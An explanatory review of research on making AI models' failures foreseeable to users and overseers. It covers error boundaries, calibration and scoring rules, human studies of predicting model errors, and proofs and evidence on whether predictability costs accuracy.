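# Training AI Models So That Others Can Foresee Their Failures, and What It Costs in Capability

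## What it means to foresee a model's failure

A machine-learning model's accuracy is the share of inputs it gets right. Two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how well people can predict which inputs they will get wrong. Researchers have developed several ways to train models whose failures are easier to predict. They penalise a model for treating reworded versions of the same question differently, reward it for accurately estimating its own chance of being right, or train it to hand difficult cases to a person. Each method trains the model for something besides right answers, so it may reduce the model's accuracy.

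Self-driving cars are the usual example. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting language models' errors, compares two of them. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other does better overall but fails at random. The paper judges the first car safer because its driver knows when to take over. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six imaginary cars, all with an expected performance of 62.5%. Bends in the road explain one car's failures, fog explains another's, and the two together explain the failures of two more. No simple rule fits the failures of the remaining two.

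The *observer* is anyone who tries to anticipate or detect a model's errors, such as a user, an overseer, an evaluator or a weaker model. A failure is *foreseeable* if the observer can predict it better than from the model's overall error rate alone. Someone who knows only that a model errs on one input in five would give every input a 20% chance of failure. An observer who can foresee failures has grounds to give one input a 60% chance and another 2%.

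Whether a failure is foreseeable depends on who or what is predicting it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formally defines unpredictability as the smallest expected loss that any predictor from a given family can reach within a given budget. For example, a classifier trained on thousands of past errors may find a pattern that no user would notice.

Foreseeing a model's failures means learning its *error boundary*, the line between inputs it gets right and inputs it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines this boundary as a function that returns true or false for each input and the model's output on it. It differs from a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the labels the classifier gives. A medical model might err only for older patients with high blood pressure, which a doctor could remember. Users form a "mental model" of the error boundary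 from experience, and experiments suggest that they learn clean boundaries much better than blurred ones.

### What the observer has in hand

An observer who has only the model's past record, and has not seen the next input, can predict how often the model will fail. Such an observer can choose between two products, or estimate from a limited test how often a model will fail in deployment. A rule or model that makes this kind of estimate is a *forecaster*. But a failure rate doesn't help the observer tell which individual cases will fail. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a supporting result by Peng and colleagues that a rule that combines human and machine judgements using only their overall accuracies generally cannot outperform the better of the two.

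An observer who has seen the new input can check the model's record on that type of task, and still has time to withhold the input or send it elsewhere. The observer can also be software. An *assessor* is a model that learns from another model's past successes and failures to predict how that model will do on a new input. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't give their assessors the model's answers, partly so that a persuasive wrong answer cannot distort the prediction and partly to avoid running the model on inputs where it will predictably fail.

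The model may also give a signal of its own, such as a refusal or a confidence figure. The figure's meaning depends on when the model produces it. As Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER*, confidence before any reasoning estimates the chance of success on the question, averaged over all the answers the model might give, while confidence after reasoning concerns the one answer it did give. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models, since superseded, for both figures. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering ranked right answers above wrong ones no better than chance, but its confidence after answering was higher for the right answer in 79% of pairs of right and wrong answers. On logic puzzles, the later figure was if anything slightly worse, at 70% against 77% for the earlier one.

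Last, the observer may have the finished output, but finding a mistake in it is strictly detection, not foresight. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, study failures that begin at a particular token, the word or word-fragment a language model produces at each step. They distinguish alarms raised before that token, alarms raised during the failure, and verdicts on the whole response, because only the first kind leaves time to stop or steer the model before the failure begins. Their test case is text that falls into an endless loop. A rule based only on response length separates looping from normal responses almost perfectly, but it raises the alarm after the model has used up its entire allowance of text.

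Detecting an error after the model has made it still counts as foresight in a wider sense, because the harm usually comes from what someone does with the answer. A doctor who spots a wrong dose on the screen can foresee the overdose it would cause, even without having foreseen the model's error. Developers can also train for *legibility*, which is how easily an observer who sees an output can tell whether it is correct. The argument for counting detection as foresight is weaker for agents that delete files or send messages as they work, because they may have done the damage by the time their output is complete.

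### Calibration and its blind spot

*Capability* is the share of tasks a model solves when it tries all of them. *Coverage* is the share of inputs it answers, instead of abstaining (declining to answer) or handing the input over. The two can differ, and together they don't determine how many of the model's answers are wrong. A model that would solve 80 tasks out of 100 but abstains on 20 has 80% capability and 80% coverage. If it abstains on exactly the 20 it would get wrong, it never gives a wrong answer. If it abstains on 20 at random, on average 16 of its 80 answers are wrong.

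*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. In the notation of Finlay and colleagues, where c is 1 for a correct answer and p is the stated confidence, a model is calibrated if

Pr(c = 1 | stated confidence = p) = p

for every value of p that it uses. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right.

A model can be perfectly calibrated even if no one can foresee which of its answers will be wrong. Suppose it solves 80 of 100 tasks, states 80% confidence in every answer, and makes errors that no feature of the tasks predicts. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but neither that confidence nor any amount of experience with the model would help an observer identify the 20 wrong answers. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives a human equivalent, in which someone judges images of blood cells, half of them of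 the type in question, and answers "50%" every time. The person's calibration is perfect, but their score for *resolution*, which measures how well the judgements distinguish between cases, is zero.

Calibration can also hide a pattern in a model's failures. A model might always be right about history and always wrong about chess. If a test has four history questions for each chess question and the model reports 80% confidence on every question, it is calibrated on that test. *Beyond calibration* (2022) examines this problem, called *grouping loss*, in which inputs with the same confidence score can have very different true chances of success. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not fix the problem, because it gives all inputs with the same score the same new score.

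In the reverse case, which matters for training, a model's confidence might be high on the half of its answers that are more often right and low on the other half, while the two halves look identical to a person. Nobody could learn from the inputs where the model fails. An observer could still foresee many of the failures, but only by reading the model's confidence figure.

### Scoring the observer

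To measure foresight, the observer gives a probability of error pᵢ for each input i. The outcome eᵢ is 1 if the model then gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − eᵢ)²

Zero is perfect. The number means little without a comparison, and the natural one is an observer who always guesses the base rate, that is, the model's overall error rate q. That observer scores q(1 − q), which is 0.16 for a model that errs on a fifth of its inputs and 0.0475 for one that errs on a twentieth. Skill over the base rate is then

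skill = 1 − Brier score / q(1 − q)

so that 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 means perfect foresight. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a variant due to the statistician Robert Winkler, with the same two fixed points. They paired 41 language models with twelve simple assessors each, which read only the text of the question. Most pairs landed close to 0 and a few reached about 0.15.

Comparing an observer's predictions with a base-rate guess also handles the case of a model that always fails. An observer who predicts failure every time gets a perfect Brier score of 0, but so does the base-rate guess, so the observer gets no credit for skill.

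Chance sets a ceiling on skill. If an event really has a probability of 0.7 and nothing distinguishes one occasion from another, the best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, with an expected Brier score of 0.21, exactly what the base rate earns. Language models have a good deal of this. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, looked at two Llama models that had each attempted 522 software problems at least four times. Differences between runs of the same model on the same problem made up 42% of the variation in outcomes. An observer who sees only the problem and the model's name cannot foresee that part. (The models are old, and the share may well be different for current agents.)

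The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that, for one failure and one success picked at random, the observer gave the failure the higher chance of error. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability doesn't change it. It also doesn't depend on timing, which is why the length rule for looping text scores so well.

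The result also depends on which failures and successes are paired. In a second set of data, from seven newer models, Shi and Assunção found that 99.66% of the pairs compared different software problems. A score based only on how often other models failed a problem reached 0.92. Predictors that used the agent's work reached about 0.62 and added nothing measurable to what the problem and the model's identity provided. Knowing that a problem is hard does help foresee failure, but it doesn't show whether the current attempt is going wrong.

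### One hundred tasks

The value of foresight depends on what the observer can do with it. Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which a player earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the machine, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for doing the task without it. They set the penalty high to imitate high-stakes decisions. With these payoffs, accepting an answer earns money on average only if its chance of being right is above 16/(16 + 4), or 80%.

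If a model is right on 80 of 100 tasks and its errors are scattered, an observer who accepts every answer gains 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0, the same as never using the model. If all 20 errors fall in a category the observer knows, the observer can do those 20 tasks alone, accept the other 80 answers, and gain 320. A weaker model that is 75% right, with its 25 errors in a known category, yields a gain of 300. A model with scattered errors would need 95% accuracy to match that, found by solving 100 × (4a − 16(1 − a)) = 300 for the accuracy a.

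| Model | Earned by accepting everything | Earned by using what the observer can foresee |
|---|---|---|
| 80% right, errors scattered | 0 | 0 |
| 80% right: 96% on one known half of the tasks, 64% on the other | 0 | 160 |
| 80% right, all errors in a known category | 0 | 320 |
| 75% right, all errors in a known category | −100 | 300 |
| 95% right, errors scattered | 300 | 300 |

The row with two halves is closer to what an observer can hope for in practice. Its best forecast, 4% for one half and 36% for the other, has a Brier score of 0.134, a skill of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.75. These scores are modest, but an observer who accepts only the better half earns 160, half of what an observer with perfect foresight would earn.

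The example favors foresight in some respects. It assumes that the observer knows the category exactly and never gets a task wrong when working alone. The penalty for a wrong answer also matters. If it were 4 instead of 16, the 80% model with scattered failures would earn 240, and a model with scattered failures would need only 87.5% accuracy to match the 75% model's 300.

### Whose capability?

The 75% model is less accurate than the 80% model with scattered errors, but the person using it scores 300 points more. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to maximize the expected payoff of a person and a model working together. On a task of predicting deaths in hospital, a linear classifier lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the team's expected payoff rose from 0.694 to 0.760, on a scale where accepting a right answer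 is worth 1. On credit-risk data, the same objective lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points and raised the expected payoff by 0.013. Both gains are in a payoff computed from the model's own confidence. When the researchers scored the actual decisions instead, the payoff fell on both tasks.

A model also does not automatically benefit from having an observer. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. The combinations outperformed people working alone by about half a standard deviation. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations performed about a third of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

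Making a model's failures easier to foresee "without loss of capability" can mean two things. Either the model still solves at least the same share of tasks when it tries them all, or the model and its observer together still achieve at least as much, after accounting for the observer's work and the errors the observer misses.

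## Which errors people can predict, and how well they predict them now

People can benefit from foreseeing a model's errors only after they learn where it fails. In practice, they have to infer this from a limited number of its right and wrong answers. Researchers have tested how well people do this, first with artificial classifiers and game-playing agents and later with language models.

### Learning the errors of a simple machine

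In the online game that Bansal and colleagues built, the player works on an assembly line and decides whether each passing object is defective. An AI system called Marvin recommends an answer. The player can accept it, gaining 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 cents if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. The rule that makes an object defective is random, so players can't get better at the task itself. They can earn money only by using the feedback after each round to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong.

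The researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each version of the game and discarded the results of the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. On average, players came closer to the best possible choices as the game went on. Marvin failed on all small circles and nothing else, and one player learned this pattern piecemeal. After an early loss, the player began overriding Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and later slipped again on a small red one. The player made most of these mistakes before round 45 and eventually overrode Marvin on small circles of any color.

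Players earned more when the errors were *parsimonious*, meaning that few conditions describe them. They did better when Marvin failed on one combination of two properties, such as red squares, than when it failed on two combinations, such as red squares and small circles. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible properties, because each error then had more possible explanations. But with the number of visible properties fixed, scores rose when Marvin's single combination included more of them, even though this made the description longer. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. The errors would also become rarer, if all kinds of object are equally common.

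The researchers then made the errors stochastic, so the rule no longer fully separated failures from successes. In two versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule, and never on the others. Players found this harder, but the share who made the best choice still rose over time towards 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of those that did not, and the share stayed close to half.

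The payoffs may explain part of that last result. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting its answer earns only 1 cent on average, so a player who always pressed "compute" gave up little. Still, one would expect real models to make errors on both sides of a rule. Bansal and colleagues point out that a machine may use information its user can't see, so cases that differ for the machine look identical to the user.

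They advise developers to consider giving up a little accuracy to make errors more predictable, after estimating how much the team would lose through misplaced trust. The game supports the premise that equally accurate systems can be unequally useful, but it did not test whether giving up accuracy is worthwhile. They also acknowledge a tension in their advice, since simplifying the description of a model's errors can make the errors noisier.

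### Game agents built to fail

In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) describe a harder test, part of an explainable AI program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They paired people with an AI helper in a small custom version of the strategy game StarCraft 2, and participants could choose when to use it. The researchers had altered the helper to fail in about a third of the waves of enemies, when it would stop attacking and walk towards them. The failures had exact but strange triggers, such as an enemy being in the bottom left quarter of the map while the player had an odd number of marines.

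The researchers found no evidence that participants' understanding or results improved significantly until they received explanations of the agent's actions, although a failure with two fixed conditions should be learnable, judging by the assembly-line game. An experimenter went through the explanations with participants, asking them to read each one aloud and reflect on it. Afterwards they chose better when to use the agent, and some found ways around its flaws, such as moving their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

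The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with the game, which seems to have been a disadvantage. They expected the helper to behave like the polished opponents in commercial games, and some dismissed it after a few failures. Others understood correct explanations but rejected them because they thought no human would fail that way. Many described the helper as scared or overwhelmed, which suggested the wrong causes for its failures.

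Druce and colleagues conclude that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a complex and more capable one. This is a conjecture, because the study did not compare a simple agent with a capable one. They also trained an agent to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It played badly after trivial changes, such as starting with part of the board already painted, because it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. An observer could expect it to fail when the board looked unusual, but could predict little else about its failures.

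### What people infer from a language model's answers

People predict how a language model will do on one question by generalising from how it did on others, since its inputs have no short list of properties like color and shape. If a model can answer a college physics question, for example, they expect it to manage school arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured these inferences in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a given question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise the estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such generalisations, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

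For most random pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that were likely to change someone's mind. The revisions were fairly predictable. After training on the survey, the small language model BERT predicted which pairs would change people's beliefs with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the earlier answer was right. Its predictions suggest that people react more to failures than to successes.

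Such habits can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user may correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, then trust the stronger one with all of mathematics. The user will then get more mistakes from the stronger model, although it can answer everything the weaker one can.

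To look for this effect, Vafa and colleagues used BERT in place of people and scored eight models. If *b* is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, the score for a question is

b if the answer is right, and α(1 − b) if it is wrong,

where α is the weight on wrong answers. They then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1. With weight α, a person should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. At the 50% threshold GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and the small model Alpaca lowest, at 0.466. At 99% the order flipped. Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379.

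That reversal is the paper's best-known result, but it is slight. It rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and at the 99% threshold all eight models score within 0.013 of each other. The level of the scores is more informative. Because wrong answers carry so much weight, the score is close to the average doubt, 1 − b, on the questions a model gets wrong. Every model scored near 0.38, which means that people would have given it, on average, a little over a 60% chance on questions it then failed. However, these people had seen only one answer from an unnamed model, while regular users see many. The models are also old, and people's expectations of AI may have changed since.

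### Difficulty as a guide

The most natural guess is that a model will fail on what people find hard. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this guess on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named the largest city near a given place, answered science questions and reorganised information. The researchers gave the models each item in 15 natural wordings. They used a survey to rate the items' difficulty on a common scale from 0 to 100, based on how many people would be expected to fail. They sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (refusals and replies that didn't answer the question).

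*Difficulty concordance* measures how close a model comes to getting everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. In almost every case accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so an observer who went by difficulty would predict errors better than one who knew only the error rate. But there was almost never a level of difficulty below which a model was reliably correct. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium or high difficulty. The exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

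Models tuned to follow instructions avoided far fewer questions than the early raw models did, which largely removed a possible warning to users. They also gave many more plausible but wrong answers, and they did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty rose. In a second survey, people who checked the models' outputs often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as difficult. These checkers were dependable only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

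The third measure, *prompting stability*, is the chance that an answer stays correct, or stays not correct, when the prompt's wording changes. The tuned models were more stable than the raw ones, but some of their answers still varied with the wording at every level of difficulty. Some wordings that worked well on hard items produced more errors on easy ones.

In 2022, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that the mismatch between what models get wrong and what people find difficult might shrink over time, according to Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. The evidence since then is mixed. In a supplement to their study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from slightly later models. OpenAI's o1-preview could unscramble "electroluminescence", but it turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead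 of "yummy". The researchers picked the examples by hand, so they show that such errors still happened but not how often.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. They excelled at well-known logic and mathematics puzzles but tended to fail on versions that the researchers had made trivial, in ways that suggested the models had memorised the originals. People who judge by difficulty would predict the reverse, but if they knew about the memorising, they could predict these failures quite well by looking for questions that resemble a famous puzzle.

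Other studies find more similarity between human and model errors. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used code deliberately made hard to read. For four small reasoning models, accuracy on each task correlated with human accuracy at 0.30 to 0.47. For models tuned for coding or for following instructions, the correlation was close to zero. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem about cause and effect could mislead people and models in similar ways. In 15 of 22 combinations of question type and format, one small model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual participants' answers about as well as participants matched each other's.

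People can foresee only some of the mistakes they share with a model. Someone who knows they find a question hard can easily predict that the model will struggle with it too, but someone who would confidently give the same wrong answer will see nothing suspicious in the model's answer.

When models reason for longer, the problems that are hard for them seem to match less closely the problems that are hard for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They ran the open model GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and used its internal activations to estimate how hard each problem was for it. The correlation between this estimate and the students' difficulty fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. All of this newer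 evidence comes from models that are small or have since been superseded, so it doesn't show how well human difficulty predicts the failures of the best current systems.

Models also remained sensitive to wording. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score still dropped by 18.3% when the prompts were varied subtly. Models that were more accurate on the original prompts were not always more reliable across the variations. Qwen3-14B, for example, was less accurate than the larger Qwen3-32B but more reliable. Consistency training tries to reduce this sensitivity directly.

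### Do failures have to look human?

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, give some reason to doubt that models need to be trained to fail only on hard tasks, even if people expect failures there. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

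Average bids fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect was larger among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but that result came from an exploratory analysis.

Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment*, how well a tool's abilities match what the user already expects, from *clarity*, how certain the user is about where those abilities end. A calculator's abilities are very unlike a human's, but its limits are clear and people rely on it without hesitation. In both conditions of the experiment, the failures depended on the complexity of the diagram, so the pattern was about equally easy to notice.

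On this account, a developer could make failures foreseeable by making them regular, whether or not a person would fail in the same places. Alignment would still help, because users could learn the pattern from fewer examples. The experiment didn't test that, since it had no condition with hidden or random failures, and it measured bids rather than predictions. The bids were also an imprecise measure. Someone who expected the tool to fail as often as it had in the demonstration would have bid up to 45 cents after one failure in ten and 25 after five, a much wider range than the participants showed. They had to write their own instructions for the tool in this part, so they had other reasons to be cautious. Experiments of this kind are still scarce. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), a human-factors study, observes that little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI error.

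### How much there is to learn

When people fail to predict a model's errors, they may be missing a pattern, or there may be none. Software predictors can help tell which, because they can learn from thousands of examples without the limits of human stamina and memory. In PredictaBoard, predictors that read only the question mostly did little better than guessing from the base rate.

Lugoloobi and colleagues studied how this changes as a model reasons for longer. They compared three kinds of predictor on mathematics problems: one that used only the question's length, one that used its words, and a *linear probe*, which reads the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. The table gives the AUROC of each for predicting whether the most common of the model's five answers would be right.

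| Reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B | Problems solved | Length of question | Words in question | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

As the model solved more problems, all three predictors got worse. At high effort, predictions based on the words of the question were little better than guessing. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76, so the activations still carried information about failure that the question's wording did not reveal. An observer who has only the text therefore becomes worse at predicting failures as the model improves, even if its training doesn't change. The observer may not be worse off overall, because the model also fails on 8% of the problems instead of 13%.

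An automated system can use even imperfect predictions. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes' predictions to choose a model for each problem, and matched the accuracy of the best single model on one mathematics benchmark at up to 70% lower cost.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, tried to detect when a model misreads idioms, metaphors and similar figures of speech. Their predictor uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the words in its input. One measure is *surprisal*, −log₂ p for a word of probability p, which is higher for less likely words. Simple averages of these probabilities often flagged no errors at all. A small classifier that combined several measures, including the highest surprisal in the sentence and the model's uncertainty about the next word, detected errors on all five datasets. The gains were largest for the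 smallest models. But a user reading the same sentence doesn't see these probabilities, so only software can use them to predict errors.

### Informing the observer instead

If a model's failures follow a pattern, a developer can tell people about the pattern without changing the model, so the model loses no capability. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) argue in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* that describing the pattern is often more practical than fixing the model, since retraining takes data and may cause new failures.

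They tested the idea on 225 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some saw the answer along with a *behavior description*, a short statement of how often the AI is right on inputs of that type. The AI was a mock-up with a fixed pattern of errors. Each task had 30 items, and the AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, but only two of five in one weak group and one of five in another. For the reviews, the weak groups were very short texts and texts with many exclamation marks.

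On reviews and birds, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On satellite images, the descriptions made no significant difference to overall accuracy, probably because people were already about 90% accurate without help. But the descriptions did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any task compared with showing people the AI's answers alone, which is the comparison that matters for a developer who will deploy the AI anyway.

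The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI's errors in only one of the six weak groups, a pair of similar woodpeckers. There, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people without any AI, and the descriptions removed that loss. On the reviews, the gain over working alone came entirely from the ordinary items, where people followed the AI more. Because a review is either genuine or fake, someone who knows that the AI is right on only one in five reviews of a certain kind can reverse its answer and be right on the other four. Yet accuracy on those reviews did not significantly improve. On reviews, people with descriptions also remained less accurate than the AI alone.

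Teaching people about a model's errors before they use it has had similarly uneven results. Mozannar and colleagues taught people where GPT-3.5 tends to fail on multiple-choice questions, but found no gain in their accuracy when they worked with it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still have no better answer. They reused the earlier study's questions and lessons but asked 20 participants only whether they would use the AI for each question.

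Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures better after the lesson, and the average improvement was large. However, the study had no untaught group, and participants saw the same questions both times, which may explain some of the gain. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. The drops seem to have happened because participants applied descriptions to questions that didn't really fit them.

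Teaching people failure patterns also depends on someone finding them. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic methods for doing this against patterns they already knew. The simplest method, giving a language model all the errors and asking what they have in common, came close to recovering the known patterns. The method used for the earlier lessons did noticeably worse, which may be another reason those lessons failed.

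Stronger models may have fewer error patterns that users can be taught. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by the skill each one requires, and looked for skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Part of that drop is expected, because a more accurate model will have fewer skills with such a high error rate, and a lower threshold would find more. But a user who had learned which skill GPT-4o was weak on would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of its mistakes.

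## When predictable errors must cost accuracy and when they need not

Telling people about a model's errors doesn't reduce its capability, but it can't help them foresee errors that follow no pattern. To make those foreseeable, a developer has to change the model, usually by adding a second goal to its training. A short proof shows that, at the optimum, giving the second goal more weight can never improve performance on the first. But it can leave accuracy unchanged, because many models may be equally accurate but make different errors.

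### Why a penalty cannot raise performance

Suppose training looks for the model x that maximises

f(x) − β g(x)

where f is performance, g is how badly the observer predicts the model's results, and β is the weight on predictability. Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum (2025), in *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use this objective for agents that play games or control simulated robots. Their f is the agent's expected reward, and their g is the mean squared gap between that reward and an evaluator's estimate of it. They prove that if the evaluator's method stays the same, a larger β never gives a larger f.

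Let x₁ be the best model for weight β₁ and x₂ the best for a larger weight β₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own weight:

f(x₁) − β₁g(x₁) ≥ f(x₂) − β₁g(x₂)

f(x₂) − β₂g(x₂) ≥ f(x₁) − β₂g(x₁)

Adding the two inequalities cancels the performance terms and leaves

(β₂ − β₁)(g(x₁) − g(x₂)) ≥ 0

Since β₂ is larger than β₁, g(x₂) cannot exceed g(x₁), so a heavier penalty never makes the model less predictable. Rearranging the first inequality then gives

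f(x₁) − f(x₂) ≥ β₁(g(x₁) − g(x₂)) ≥ 0

so the model with the heavier penalty performs no better. Nothing in the proof depends on games or robots. It holds for any kind of model and any fixed way of scoring the observer.

For example, suppose a developer can choose among three models, and g is the observer's Brier score.

| Model | Accuracy (f) | Brier score (g) | f − βg at β = 0 | At β = 1 | At β = 3 |
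|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: errors scattered | 0.90 | 0.09 | **0.90** | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| B: errors partly follow a pattern | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.88 | **0.83** | 0.73 |
| C: all errors in a known category | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

As β rises, the best choice moves from A to B to C, and accuracy falls from 90% to 88% to 80%. If there were also a model D, as accurate as A and as predictable as B, it would tie with A when there is no penalty and be the best choice for any β between 0 and 2. The developer would gain predictability without losing accuracy until β passes 2 and C becomes the best choice. This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that performance can't rise. Whether predictability lowers accuracy in practice depends on whether models like D exist and whether training can find them.

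If g is the plain Brier score and A and B are the only alternatives, any β above 17.6 favors a model that always fails. Defining g as skill over the base rate removes that incentive.

The proof compares exact optima, which real training rarely reaches, and a model that is best on its training data may not be best on new inputs. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) studies a similar problem, in which a learner may choose only among models that people find interpretable. It splits a model's error rate into *approximation error*, the lowest rate that any permitted model could reach, and *estimation error*, the extra errors made because limited data lead the learner to a worse model. Restricting the choice can never lower the approximation error, but it may lower the estimation error by leaving fewer ways to overfit.

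Suppose the unrestricted learner has 8% approximation error and 4% estimation error, while the restricted one has 9% and 1%. The restricted learner is then better, with a total error of 10% against 12%. With unlimited data, the estimation errors would vanish and the restricted learner would be worse by one percentage point. A penalty for unpredictability could improve accuracy in the same way, but a developer with plenty of data shouldn't count on it.

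Dziugaite and colleagues also show that a good simple model can exist but be too hard to find. In their example, a short logical formula fits the data perfectly, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always find one that short, though a longer formula that works equally well is easy to learn.

Finally, the proof assumes that the observer's method doesn't change. If the observer learns along with the model, the same argument applies to the two as a pair, so a heavier penalty still can't raise performance at their joint optimum. But performance may fall less than with a fixed observer, because the observer can reduce g by learning, so the model needs to change less.

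### Equally accurate models with different errors

Models like D may be common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. They trained the image classifier ResNet-50 fifty times, changing only the random seed. The copies all scored about 75.9% on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but two copies disagreed, on average, on 16% of the images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, which show objects in unusual settings. A stronger classifier, BiT, scored 86.2% on ImageNet, and its copies disagreed on 6.4% of the ImageNet images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

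So an arbitrary seed partly determined which images each copy got wrong. D'Amour and colleagues infer that developers can often push training towards the behavior they want without lowering the ordinary test score. They also describe cases where the wanted behavior does lower it. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, so a model that ignores them will do worse on test images that have them, even if it works better for patients nobody has examined yet.

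The statistician Leo Breiman named this abundance of good models the *Rashomon effect*, after the film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given type whose error rate is within a small tolerance ε of the best. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) studies *predictive multiplicity*, which occurs when models in the set give conflicting predictions for the same case.

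Their smallest example has 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 for each of the four combinations. The right label is "positive" when exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier can get all 100 right, but four different ones get 75 right, each failing on a different combination. A user could therefore learn the error boundary of any of the four in minutes. A developer could pick the one that fails where people can most easily manage without it, without losing accuracy.

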